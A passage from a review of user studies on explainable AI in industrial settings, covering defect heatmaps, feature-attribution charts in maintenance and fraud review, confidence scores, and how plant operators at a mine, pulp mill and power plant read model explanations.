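The map was not faithful either. When Lee prevented this part of the model from attending to the image, no decision changed at the standard threshold, because the information reached it by another route. Other ways of locating the defect, such as asking the model about each region separately, worked better, but none matched programs built for that purpose. The result shows that a model can detect defects well and still highlight them poorly, but it concerns a single family of models, and an anomaly heatmap like the one at Siemens is much less likely to fail in this way.

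Manufacturers of inspection systems rarely publish the share of misplaced highlights, and research papers often omit it too. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) find that most papers on industrial inspection show plausible heatmaps without testing whether the coloured pixels drive the output. They ran deletion tests on four networks that classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. The measured faithfulness of the networks' usual heatmaps differed by more than a factor of two. The ranking of the networks reversed when the team blurred the deleted pixels instead of blacking them out, so a single faithfulness score is not enough to determine which heatmap is better.

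A plant can measure the placement of highlights more directly by running the system on parts with known defects. For each type of defect, it can count how often the model is right but the highlight lies away from the defect.

### Explaining the model or pointing to a place

Most of the evidence from these experiments suggests that heatmaps help inspectors by showing them where to look, rather than by explaining the model so that they can judge whether its output has a sound basis. The boxes on the chocolate moulds reduced errors from a third to 2%, even though there was no model to explain. In the Siemens task, crowdworkers gained almost as much as factory staff, although they lacked the expert knowledge to judge the basis for the model's output.

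Psychologists have studied such highlights, which they call visual cues, for about three decades. Müller and colleagues summarise this research, which covers mammography, luggage screening, surgery and the monitoring of military terrain. Cues help people find marked targets but make them worse at finding targets elsewhere, an effect called attentional tunnelling. In one mammography study, marks on healthy tissue led mammogram readers to clear patients whose cancer was elsewhere in the image.

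Cues help people most when they are usually right and when the task is difficult, but wrong cues also do the most harm in these cases. The effect also depends on the mark's design and the viewer's skill. Readers of chest X-rays found more tumours inside a full circle than inside a dashed one, but fewer outside it. In mammography, cues helped weaker readers but made the strongest ones perform worse. This is a concern for plants that plan to give heatmaps to their most experienced inspectors, although neither Senoner and colleagues nor Müller and colleagues report results separately for the most skilled participants.

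When the model raises a false alarm, showing where it detected a fault largely explains why it did so. If a heatmap marks a speck of dust, the inspector can see that the dust caused the low score and dismiss the alarm at once. This helps with oversight and fits the circuit-board results, where people with heatmaps rejected fewer faultless boards than the model did. But if the model overlooks a crack, the heatmap doesn't show where it is, and a blank heatmap may even reassure the inspector. In the second chocolate experiment, errors on missed faults rose by about 8 points, but this difference was not statistically significant.

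A further experiment could separate the two effects. One group of inspectors would see the model's heatmap, and another would see marks from an independent program that locates defects equally well. If both groups performed equally well, plants that want better accept-or-reject decisions should choose the display that locates defects most accurately, even if it is not the most faithful explanation. Faithfulness would still matter to engineers looking for flaws in the model.

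### Judging the image and judging the model

A broader review supports this difference between inspectors and engineers. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), Romy Müller, who also led the chocolate experiments, compared 68 user studies of heatmaps for image models. Of these, 47 included a condition without heatmaps. At least one comparison showed a benefit in 55% of those 47 studies, a disadvantage in 30% and no effect in 70%. The choice of heatmap method had little influence.

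The type of task mattered more. Heatmaps usually helped people judge an image only if the model was right, as in the chocolate experiments. In tasks that involved judging the model, such as predicting its output or reporting a bias, they usually helped only if the model was wrong. Heatmaps may therefore be more useful to someone who reviews a model before release than to an inspector who passes or rejects parts.

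This is only suggestive for industry. Domain experts took part in just six of the 68 studies, and eight studies used specialised images (six medical, one sonar and one of chess positions). Adebayo and colleagues also found in their tests that explanations were ineffective at revealing shortcuts the user did not already suspect. Neither Senoner and colleagues nor Müller and colleagues asked participants whether the model itself was sound, so whether inspectors can recognise something like the chalk-ring shortcut remains untested in both settings.

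### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have repeated the Siemens experiment independently with factory inspectors. In the closest recent comparison, *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), participants checked whether software had correctly aligned two-dimensional with three-dimensional medical images. Their accuracy, weighted to reflect how often the AI is right in practice, was 55% without AI, 71% with AI, and 68% with AI and explanations. They often failed to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Even so, they rated the version with explanations as more helpful and trustworthy.

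Such ratings are a poor substitute for counting errors. After the Siemens task, Senoner and colleagues asked participants to rate whether the system "provides clear explanations for its outputs" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.0 among people who had seen heatmaps and 4.6 among people who had seen only a score, with no explanation.

Some new research still measures impressions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) uses a scenario very similar to the one at Siemens, with a circuit board, a score from 0 to 100, a threshold of 90 and an anomaly heatmap. It adds a text written by a language model, explaining that the heatmap marks where an anomaly is but not why it occurred or what type of defect it is. This warning is sensible, but the study measures whether 128 participants felt that they understood and trusted the display, not whether they noticed more errors.

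According to *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026), most research on detecting industrial anomalies has concentrated on model accuracy, sensors and automated monitoring, and little of it has examined how inspectors work. The paper also notes that experts who agree on a defect's location may still disagree about its exact outline. Scores that reward a precise outline may therefore be a poor measure of whether a highlight is good enough for an inspector.

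### Differences from a real inspection line

The main result of the Siemens experiment is statistically sound. Senoner and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and used one-sided tests, which can detect that heatmaps help but not that they harm. Doubling the reported p-value for the overruled outputs, from 0.007 to about 0.014, gives the two-sided value, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The one-sided tests matter more for the radiologists, because a decline in overruling could not have counted as significant.

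The researchers excluded eight of the original 56 factory participants. Six ran out of time (five of them in the group without heatmaps), one approved every board, and one was far less accurate than the rest of the heatmap group. With all eight included, the gain in balanced accuracy was slightly larger, at 8.1 points. However, the gain in detected defects was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept the very inaccurate participant and excluded the other seven.

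The chocolate experiments relied largely on students, who had no experience of the product and no responsibility for what left the factory. Five seconds per mould may also have encouraged shortcuts that an inspector with more time would not take, although inspectors on fast lines do work under time pressure, and for whole shifts. The Siemens task lasted at most 35 minutes and the Dresden sessions about an hour, which is too short to show how people's habits change after months with the same system.

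Defects were also far more common than on most production lines, making up 14% of the circuit boards and about two thirds of the chocolate moulds. At Siemens, 26 of the model's 29 alarms were real. If the same model worked on a line where 1% of boards were defective, 10,000 boards would produce about 93 real alarms and 173 false ones, so only about one alarm in three would be real. Inspectors might become quick to dismiss alarms, and a misplaced highlight would make it easier to dismiss a real one. Müller and colleagues point out that a high defect rate can be realistic when inspectors review only the images a model is uncertain about. A plant that works this way is closer to the experimental conditions than one that shows its inspectors every part.

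## Experiments with feature scores in alarm and maintenance decisions

A technician who learns that vibration added 0.40 to a failure score cannot check that number as directly as an inspector can check a highlighted spot against the product. In controlled experiments, showing people charts of feature scores has not made them significantly more accurate than showing them the model's output alone, although several of these experiments were too small to detect a useful gain. The evidence is thinnest on oversight itself, because only one experiment separately counted how often people overruled wrong outputs.

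### Maintenance experiments

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto, ten of whom had worked in the process industry. The students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. For every case, the screen showed a decision aid's answer, a diagram of the system, graphs of the sensor readings and a table of thresholds. Depending on the condition, it also showed how much weight the aid had given to each of five features, the if-then rules behind its answer, both or neither. Each student judged 48 cases, twelve per condition, and the aid was wrong in eight of the 48.

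The researchers set the weights and the errors by hand, starting from a model trained on hydraulic sensor data. In four of the wrong cases the aid used a reading that the company's rules did not allow. In the other four it gave too much weight to a reading that the rules treated as noisy. A careful look at the weights could therefore have exposed the errors. Compared with the plain screen, the weights had these effects:

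| | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement of the component | 1.52 | 0.99 to 2.34 |
| Right answer accepted | 1.61 | 0.96 to 2.66 |
| Wrong answer overruled | 1.43 | 0.60 to 3.36 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the students were more likely to respond correctly when they saw the weights. (The intervals follow from the standard errors in the paper.) None of the effects is statistically significant, and trust, workload, confidence and response time did not change significantly either. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues conclude that disclosing a decision aid's rationale does not necessarily affect performance. That conclusion is fair, but the experiment can't show that the weights are useless. All three estimates are above 1, and the interval for overruling ranges from a 40% reduction in the odds to more than a tripling. Each student saw only two wrong answers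 per condition, so that estimate is based on 48 decisions with the weights and 48 without.

The weights were also unlikely to help in this task because the students had learned to find the right answer themselves, by reading five sensor values, comparing each with its threshold and averaging the resulting probabilities. Students who did this arithmetic did not need to know how the aid reached its answer, and a plant with such a procedure would have little need for a model.

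A driving-simulator experiment at Mississippi State University, completed in 2026, is closer to real fault-finding. Participants drove a vehicle that broke down and had to identify the fault with the help of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. They got the model's output with no explanation, a graphical one, a written one or both. The experiment measured how accurately they identified the fault, how confident and satisfied they were, and how fast they completed the drive. The university's public summary describes this design but gives no results, so the experiment is not yet evidence for or against the explanations.

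*XAgentMaint* (2026) reports that, among 22 participants, those who received a written explanation finished diagnostic tasks 28% faster than those who saw only a numerical score. However, a language model wrote the explanations using 1,800 maintenance records and six documents on failure modes, so they contained information about past faults that no attribution chart includes. The published abstract gives no accuracy figure, so it doesn't show whether the faster diagnoses were right at least as often.

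None of these experiments compares attribution charts with the model's output alone for trained plant staff working on the kind of sensor data they normally use. The closest studies are of people in offices who sort a model's alerts into true and false.

### Sorting true alerts from false ones

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes two experiments with 159 people in total. Most were students with some knowledge of machine learning, which domain experts in a plant usually lack.

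In the first experiment, a model flagged people in census data as earning more than $50,000 a year, and 102 undergraduates judged whether it was right. They judged ten alerts twice, first with the model's confidence score and five features of the person, then with a SHAP chart as well. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points, which makes this one of the few informative null results in the field. However, the students judged the same alert twice within minutes, so some may have repeated their first answer.

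The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each alert only once. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate and doctoral students, judged a model's predictions about school pupils' mathematics results from 13 features. SHAP again made no significant difference, but the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of a correct answer with SHAP could have been from half to two and a half times the odds without it.

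The charts influenced how people reasoned. For one pupil, the SHAP chart gave the number of absences a large score, and 11 of the 29 people who had the chart mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who had none. Weerts and colleagues found no case in which a chart made people neglect a feature that others had considered. People with charts therefore considered more features but were no better at recognising false alerts. This is understandable, because the model may rely on absences whether its prediction is right or wrong.

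### Professional fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional fraud analysts who review purchases at a large online retailer. A model automatically approves low-risk purchases and blocks high-risk ones, and the analysts decide the uncertain cases. They first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's score, and finally also a chart of the six most important of the model's 111 features. The charts came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees.

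Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They lowered the share of fraudulent purchases from half to 15%, the true rate for these uncertain cases, and let the analysts pass a purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They measured lost revenue as well as accuracy, and added two kinds of fake chart. One listed random features and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

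| | Accuracy (2021) | Seconds per case (2021) | Accuracy (2022) | Revenue lost (2022) | Seconds per case (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| With score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
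| With score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

Neither study demonstrates that adding charts improves on the score alone. In 2021, analysts seemed to do worse when they saw the score, and the charts seemed to make up most of the loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that this study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to the explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. In 2022, with a more realistic design, the score helped the analysts instead, and the charts added nothing.

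The artificial fraud rate probably explains much of that change. Analysts who are used to about one fraud in seven cases will approve most of what they see. When they were shown the score in 2021, they approved more than three quarters of the purchases, although half were fraudulent. Their accuracy was 51%, close to chance.

Accuracy is a poor measure at the true fraud rate too, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore weighted each mistake by its cost, counting a missed fraud as three times the purchase price and a wrongly blocked customer as 0.8 times. On this measure, neither the score nor any chart made a significant difference.

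The charts slowed the analysts down and made them more confident. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, though the increase for SHAP was not significant. The times don't measure only the analysts' own work, because they include ten minutes for every purchase passed to a senior colleague. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved by the score came from analysts referring fewer purchases. Of the 16 seconds added by SHAP, 6 came from slightly more frequent referrals and 10 from the analysts' own work.

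A plant manager would worry that the analysts caught only 38% to 41% of frauds with the real charts, compared with 49% with the score alone. The drop is not statistically significant, because each display was used for only about 75 frauds. The charts also may not have caused it. The displays always came in the same order, so the analysts may have become more willing to approve purchases as the experiment went on. With the fake charts, which came last, they caught 30% to 39%.

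These studies resemble an alarm desk in a plant more closely than the student experiments do. The analysts were experienced in their field, the model had many inputs, and missing a real problem was worse than raising a false alarm. But for the uncertain purchases, the model gave only a score between its two thresholds, so the analysts had no definite verdict to follow or overrule. The results therefore can't show whether charts reduce overreliance.

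Amarasinghe and colleagues also describe a flaw in a well-known medical test of SHAP, in which five anaesthetists used a model with explanations to predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with the explained model than with no model at all, but the model's predictions alone might have helped them just as much. Any plant trial that introduces a model and its explanation charts together has the same problem.

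### Confidence scores and SHAP-style charts

A plain statement of a model's certainty might help people decide when to rely on the model, even if a chart of feature scores does not. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested both on predicting who earns more than $50,000. Participants recruited online first made their own prediction for each of 40 people. They then received information from the model and chose between its answer and their own. The model was right in 75% of cases, and participants working alone were right in about 65%.

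The first experiment, with 72 people, tested confidence scores, phrased as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar cases. People who saw these scores switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. People who did not see them relied on the model about equally at all confidence levels. The scores had the effect that designers want, but the final decisions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases in which the model was unsure were also hard for people, who had no better answer of their own.

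The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of Shapley values. In principle, the chart shows how certain the model is, because the bars add up to its output. When the bars for and against a high income nearly cancel out, the model's confidence is low. However, whatever the model's confidence, participants switched to its answer about as often as people with no extra information, and their final accuracy did not improve.

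The chart experiment had only nine participants, whom Zhang and colleagues compared with two groups of nine from the first experiment, so it is weak evidence that charts have no effect. It is better evidence that charts have less effect than confidence scores, since people shown scores switched significantly more often than people shown charts, even in groups this small. This advantage depends on scores that match the model's real success rate, as they did here. A failure-prediction model that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time would encourage overreliance.

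Another part of the first experiment tested a situation common in plants, where staff know something that the model does not. Some participants used a model that had no access to marital status, the most informative feature. They saw each person's marital status on the screen, with a note that the model did not use it. They relied on the model just as much as the other participants and benefited no more from its confidence scores. However, removing the feature had lowered the model's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave them little advantage. An operator who knows that the crew has just switched products may have a much larger one.

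### When the explanation itself is wrong

The computer tests described earlier rank explanation methods by how faithfully they represent the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether these differences affect what people understand. The researchers created artificial signals of 200 readings, each containing a peak or a dip 30 readings long among random movements of similar size. A simulated AI labelled a signal "A" if it contained the peak and "B" if it contained the dip. A heatmap over the curve was meant to mark the part that determined the label, and the researchers shifted it to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or dip.

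Each of 200 online participants saw heatmaps of only one quality level. They practised on 20 signals with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 new ones. In this forward simulation test, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Heatmap on the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Participants' accuracy was significantly lower at heatmap correctness levels of 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. At the two lowest levels, no participant got more than 75% of the answers right, so heatmaps that were mostly correct were of little use.

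Fully correct heatmaps did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule afterwards. The heatmaps showed where to look, but people still had to work out what mattered there. People's impressions of their own understanding were also unreliable. Of those with the worst heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect ones.

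Baer and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which prior knowledge could not help. These figures may therefore understate what experts can do with a good heatmap, since a vibration analyst may immediately recognise the type of damage from a highlighted burst in a bearing signal. Analysts may also notice when a heatmap marks an implausible stretch of the signal. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it compares better explanations with worse ones but cannot show how either compares with no explanation.

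The fraud study's results with fake charts differed from those of Baer and colleagues. The analysts rated the information on their screen much lower when the charts listed random or irrelevant features, so they noticed that something was wrong, but their decisions were about as good as with real charts. The results probably differed because the analysts had the full details of each purchase and could ignore the chart, whereas Baer and colleagues' participants had no other information. More faithful explanations may therefore matter most to people who depend on them, such as an engineer trying to work out what a model has learned.

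### Meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23).

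A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, so some accounts of this result are wrong to say that the two together do worse than either alone. For example, the Siemens staff who saw only a score were less accurate than the model by itself. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the research took place, combinations did better on tasks at which people outperform the AI.

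The −0.23 pools many tasks and many ways of combining people with AI, so it does not estimate the effect of explanations. An earlier synthesis addressed that effect more directly by including only experiments with explanations. It found that explainable AI improved people's performance overall, but that adding explanations brought no gain over the AI's predictions alone. The Siemens result shows that such an average can hide benefits in particular tasks.

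Short experiments may also miss benefits that develop slowly. Baer and colleagues' participants typically finished in 12 minutes and Zhang and colleagues' in half an hour, whereas plant staff may work with the same model for years. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which builds on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, treats such gradual learning as a neglected way to improve results.

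### What the experiments measured

The following comparison breaks down the results by outcome for the experiments that added feature scores to a model's output:

| | Accuracy | Wrong outputs overruled | Right outputs accepted | Confidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajabiyazdi and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
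| Weerts and colleagues | Equal within 5 points (first experiment) | Not separated | Not separated | – | Inconclusive |
| Jesus and colleagues | No significant change | No verdict to overrule | No verdict to accept | – | No significant change |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | No significant change | No verdict to overrule | No verdict to accept | Higher | Slower |
| Zhang and colleagues | No significant change | Not separated | Not separated | – | – |

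Only the Toronto experiment fills the column that matters most for oversight, with its 48 decisions per condition.

Zhang and colleagues use an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan to show why the missing columns matter. People in the experiment tried to detect deceptive text with help from a model that was right 87% of the time, while unaided people were right 51% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy, but they also made people more willing to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. When a model is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will look like a success, and in a plant it would keep looking like one until the model failed.

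### Why the charts did not help

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, computer scientists at the University of Washington, argued in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. For example, anyone can trace a route drawn through a maze to check that it reaches the exit. A bar chart of feature scores usually doesn't allow such a check, because a technician can confirm that vibration is high without knowing whether that means this bearing will fail. Fok and Weld think that answers in most decision tasks are hard to verify whatever the explanation method, which fits the earlier contrast between circuit boards and chest X-rays.

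In a plant, unlike in an office task, people can get around this obstacle by taking a physical measurement. If the longest bar in the chart belongs to a thermometer, a technician can hold a second thermometer against the pipe. If the first one is faulty, she has shown that the model's output depends on a bad reading. The chart helps her choose what to check, but none of the experiments described above let participants take their own measurements. The verifiability argument therefore gives good reason to doubt charts that people only read on a screen, but less reason to doubt charts that guide an inspection.

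A second account attributes the lack of benefit to the tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do using only the information in people's own choices, then adds the explanation and estimates again. If the result hardly improves, the explanation contained little that people lacked. This was true of every explanation tested in an earlier experiment on whether a text is positive or negative, so it was no surprise that they helped little. In another experiment, on deceptive text, all three explanations reliably improved decisions. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they miss.

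The same reasoning applies to several of the null results. The Toronto students had a complete procedure of their own, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model picked up the same signals as the analysts. If this is right, a chart could help an operator with four hundred sensors notice one she would never have opened, but it would do little for an expert who already checks the right sensors.

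Small samples are the remaining possible explanation for most of the results, though not for those of the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues, which had 978 pairs of judgements. Suppose a chart raises the share of wrong outputs that technicians overrule from 60% to 75%, which would be a worthwhile improvement for a plant. An experiment would need about 150 decisions on wrong outputs per display to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual significance level, and more if the same few people made many of the decisions. If the model is wrong in one case out of six, as in Toronto, that means about 900 cases per display. Researchers can shorten the experiment by adding errors, but then participants face a less reliable model than the one they would use at work. That could distort the results, just as an unrealistic share of fraud probably distorted the analysts' apparent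 performance in the first fraud study.

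## Interviews and trials with plant operators

Control-room operators can use feature scores to decide which sensors to look at first. But in the most thorough trial of these scores with operators, most did not use them to predict the model's forecast, and some thought the scores described the plant itself. Unlike the students and fraud analysts in the previous experiments, the operators saw models of processes they run every day. The groups were small, from three to fourteen people, and most of the studies come from EXPLAIN, a research project on explainable AI for industrial staff.

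### A forecasting dashboard at a mine and a pulp mill

That trial took place at two Swedish companies, the mining company Boliden and the forestry group Södra. Boliden's operators run flotation, in which air bubbles lift copper minerals out of a slurry of ground ore. Södra's operators run a digester, which cooks wood chips with chemicals to dissolve lignin, the substance that holds wood fibres together. They guide their adjustments by the Kappa value, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp. An adjustment to the digester takes several hours to show an effect, so a good forecast would let operators act before the pulp is off target.

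Researchers from ABB and several universities built a dashboard that forecast the copper concentration at the mine and Kappa at the mill. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, describe how they tested it, and Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, report what the operators said. Eight mine operators and six mill operators took part. The dashboard had four parts:

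- the forecast, drawn as a continuation of the recent curve;
- bands that indicated how accurate earlier forecasts had been;
- a matrix of importance scores for the sensors;
- plots of single sensors, with attention scores for the moments that counted most.

Both models were temporal fusion transformers, neural networks for time series that calculate a weight for every input as part of each forecast. The dashboard displayed these weights as importance scores. Zhang and colleagues describe feature importance as a post-hoc technique, but these scores come from the model itself. The trial therefore shows how operators read a chart of attributions, but it does not test SHAP, LIME or any other post-hoc algorithm. Operators might have made different mistakes with a chart that had positive and negative bars.

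For safety reasons, the sessions took place away from the control room, with one operator and two researchers. The researchers introduced one part of the dashboard at a time and asked the operator to say aloud what it showed before anyone explained it. This order exposed misunderstandings that an introduction would have hidden. The operator then did a forward simulation test. A researcher covered a new forecast with paper and left the explanations visible. The operator pointed to where the curve would go under the paper and said how many units it would rise or fall.

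### Predicting the hidden forecast

Only four of the 13 operators, two of seven at the mill and two of six at the mine, used the importance and attention scores to predict the forecast. These four had also shown a better grasp of the explanations while thinking aloud. The others based their predictions on the sensors they normally check at work.

The group sizes of seven and six do not match the participant list in Brorsson and colleagues' paper, which has six mill operators and eight mine operators. The paper does not explain the difference. The share is about three in ten whether the total was 13 or 14. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 61% (the 95% confidence interval for 4 of 13).

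Relying on familiar sensors was sensible. Importance scores of this kind have no sign, so they do not show whether a sensor raises or lowers the forecast. An operator who has to give a number must therefore read the sensors and apply their knowledge of the process. Brorsson and colleagues also point out that hiding the forecast put operators in their usual position of having to judge where the process is heading.

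This makes the test hard to interpret. If the model is accurate, an operator who predicts the process correctly will also predict the model correctly, even without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect. When the model is wrong, an operator who understands it should predict its incorrect forecast, while one who understands only the process should predict the correct value. The paper does not report how close the operators' predictions came to the model's forecasts.

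The operators' own method, making a forecast before seeing the model's, may be more useful for oversight than the method the trial was meant to test. An operator who expects a Kappa of 30 and then sees the model forecast 38 has a reason to investigate, even without an explanation. It would be simple to change a dashboard to show the model's forecast only after the operator has committed to her own, but the trial did not examine whether this would catch more errors.

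The flotation sessions also produced an unplanned finding. All eight mine operators struggled to find the information they needed for their predictions, and it emerged only after several follow-up questions that the dashboard lacked sensors they normally take into account. If the model lacked those inputs too, the operators had discovered a limitation its developers needed to know about. The importance matrix could not have shown this limitation because it ranks only the model's inputs.

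The trial took place in a separate room, which limits how far its results apply to behaviour on shift. The operators could not adjust the real process, so their answers had no effect on pulp or copper production. In the control room they would have had their usual trend displays and perhaps even less reason to consult the matrix. But they first saw the dashboard in the session, and some might have learned to use it after a few weeks.

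### Importance mistaken for cause and control

Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first glance. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways in which they misread the dashboard:

| On the dashboard | What some operators took it to mean | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| High importance for a sensor | The sensor will change the copper or Kappa value | The network gave the sensor a large weight |
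| A model with important features | The model adjusts these features to improve the result | The model only forecasts |
| Bands for past accuracy | The range in which the copper or Kappa value should stay | How close earlier forecasts had come |
| A code for the day of the month | Unclear why the model uses it | The network received the date as an input |

The most widespread belief, held in some version by most participants at both sites, was that the model adjusts things by itself. A few thought it could act on the process directly, by dosing reagents at the mine or changing the cooking at the mill. They had good reason to think so, because both plants already have automatic functions that calculate and apply the best dose of a liquid, and the new screen looked to operators like another of these. Zhang and colleagues warn that such operators may become passive, or hesitate to give feedback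 for fear of disturbing the process. An operator who sees a forecast of off-target pulp and assumes the software is already correcting the problem will wait, and the batch will be lost.

A label reading "forecast only, no control" might prevent that mistake, but the accuracy bands were harder to fix. Even after the researchers explained them, operators generally did not use them to judge how much to rely on the current forecast.

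Small groups can reveal a misreading but are poor for measuring how common it is. If one operator in five makes a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of 14 will make it is 96%. Zhang and colleagues also mostly write "most", "some" or "a few" without giving counts.

Operators who knew little about AI commonly confused importance with cause. At the mill, this led them to ask why Kappa was an important feature for forecasting Kappa, which looked absurd to them because Kappa doesn't cause itself. Past Kappa helps the forecast because the last few values of a slow process are usually among the best predictors of the next one. The operators were applying the standard they use in their work, where explaining a rise in Kappa means identifying what caused it.

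The wording of such charts encourages a causal reading. According to *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022), feature-based explanations have the form of causal statements, in which an outcome occurs because a feature has a certain value. If a chart attributes a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment to a job seeker's age, a reader will easily conclude that age causes unemployment.

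People with research training make the same mistake. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found problematic interpretations in 42.5% of them. Some treated a positive SHAP value as evidence that a factor promotes the outcome in the real world. The mistake therefore has causes other than a lack of technical education, and a short course in machine learning may not prevent it.

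### Why the distinction matters in a controlled process

The gap between importance and cause is especially wide in plants, because operators react to what they see and their reactions end up in the training data. An invented digester shows the effect. Suppose the incoming wood varies in how hard it is to cook, and no sensor measures this hardness, *w*. Each unit of hardness raises Kappa by one, and each unit of additional cooking, *h*, lowers it by one:

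$$K = 30 + w - h$$

The operators recognise hard wood from experience and cook it longer, but they compensate for only half of the hardness, so *h* = *w*/2. Substituting *w* = 2*h* gives

$$K = 30 + 2h - h = 30 + h$$

In the mill's records, Kappa is one unit higher for each additional unit of cooking, although cooking actually lowers Kappa. A model trained on these records can forecast Kappa perfectly from the amount of cooking, and a faithful explanation of the model will give cooking a very high score.

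The operator knows that cooking affects Kappa, so he finds the score reassuring. But the model has learned the relationship backwards. The score has no sign, so the chart doesn't show the reversed direction, which would have made him suspicious. The forecasts stay accurate until the crew changes its habits. If a new shift supervisor has the operators compensate fully, so that *h* = *w*, Kappa will stay at 30, but the model will forecast 34 for wood with a hardness of 4.

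Real models have many more inputs and may infer the hardness of the wood from some of them, so the error may be smaller than in this example. The example still shows why agreement between an importance chart and an operator's causal knowledge is weak evidence that a model is sound. The sensor ranked highest in the chart may be the one the operator considers most important, even if the model has learned a different effect for it than the operator expects.

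It also casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that an explanation gives operators a basis for judging forecasts when it features the variables they consider essential, even if the model relies on others. Operators would probably find such an explanation easier to use and trust it more, but it would hide conflicts between the model and their knowledge that could expose a faulty model. A dashboard can show operators' preferred sensors in a trend plot without presenting them as the reasons for the forecast.

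### An anomaly to locate in a power plant

Operators at the Boxberg power plant reacted very differently to a chart of sensor contributions. Dix and colleagues presented their anomaly display, described earlier, during a training day in September 2023 and then interviewed five operators from the energy company LEAG for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people with decades at the plant. They rated each part of the display from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

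All five gave their highest rating to the ring chart of each sensor's share in the anomaly. They said they would use it during troubleshooting to decide where to send the field operator, who inspects and repairs equipment on site. Most also rated the plot of actual against expected readings "absolutely helpful", because comparing a signal with its normal range currently takes many manual steps.

Much of the contrast with the Swedish trial comes from the difference in tasks. Operators investigating an anomaly want to know where it is, and a list of the sensors that deviate most from normal shows them, even if they have no idea how an autoencoder works. When operators get a forecast instead, they want to know whether to believe it and what to do about it, and a list of weights tells them neither.

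Misreading the chart also does less harm at Boxberg. An operator who takes the sensor with the largest share to be the cause of the trouble sends a colleague to look at the coal mill and listen to it. One field operator remarked that you can hear an engine running strangely only when you stand next to it. The chart may still send someone to a healthy sensor, since it can assign unequal shares to linked sensors, but the inspection corrects the misreading and usually only the walk is wasted. By contrast, an operator who misreads a forecasting chart may adjust the process for hours before seeing the result.

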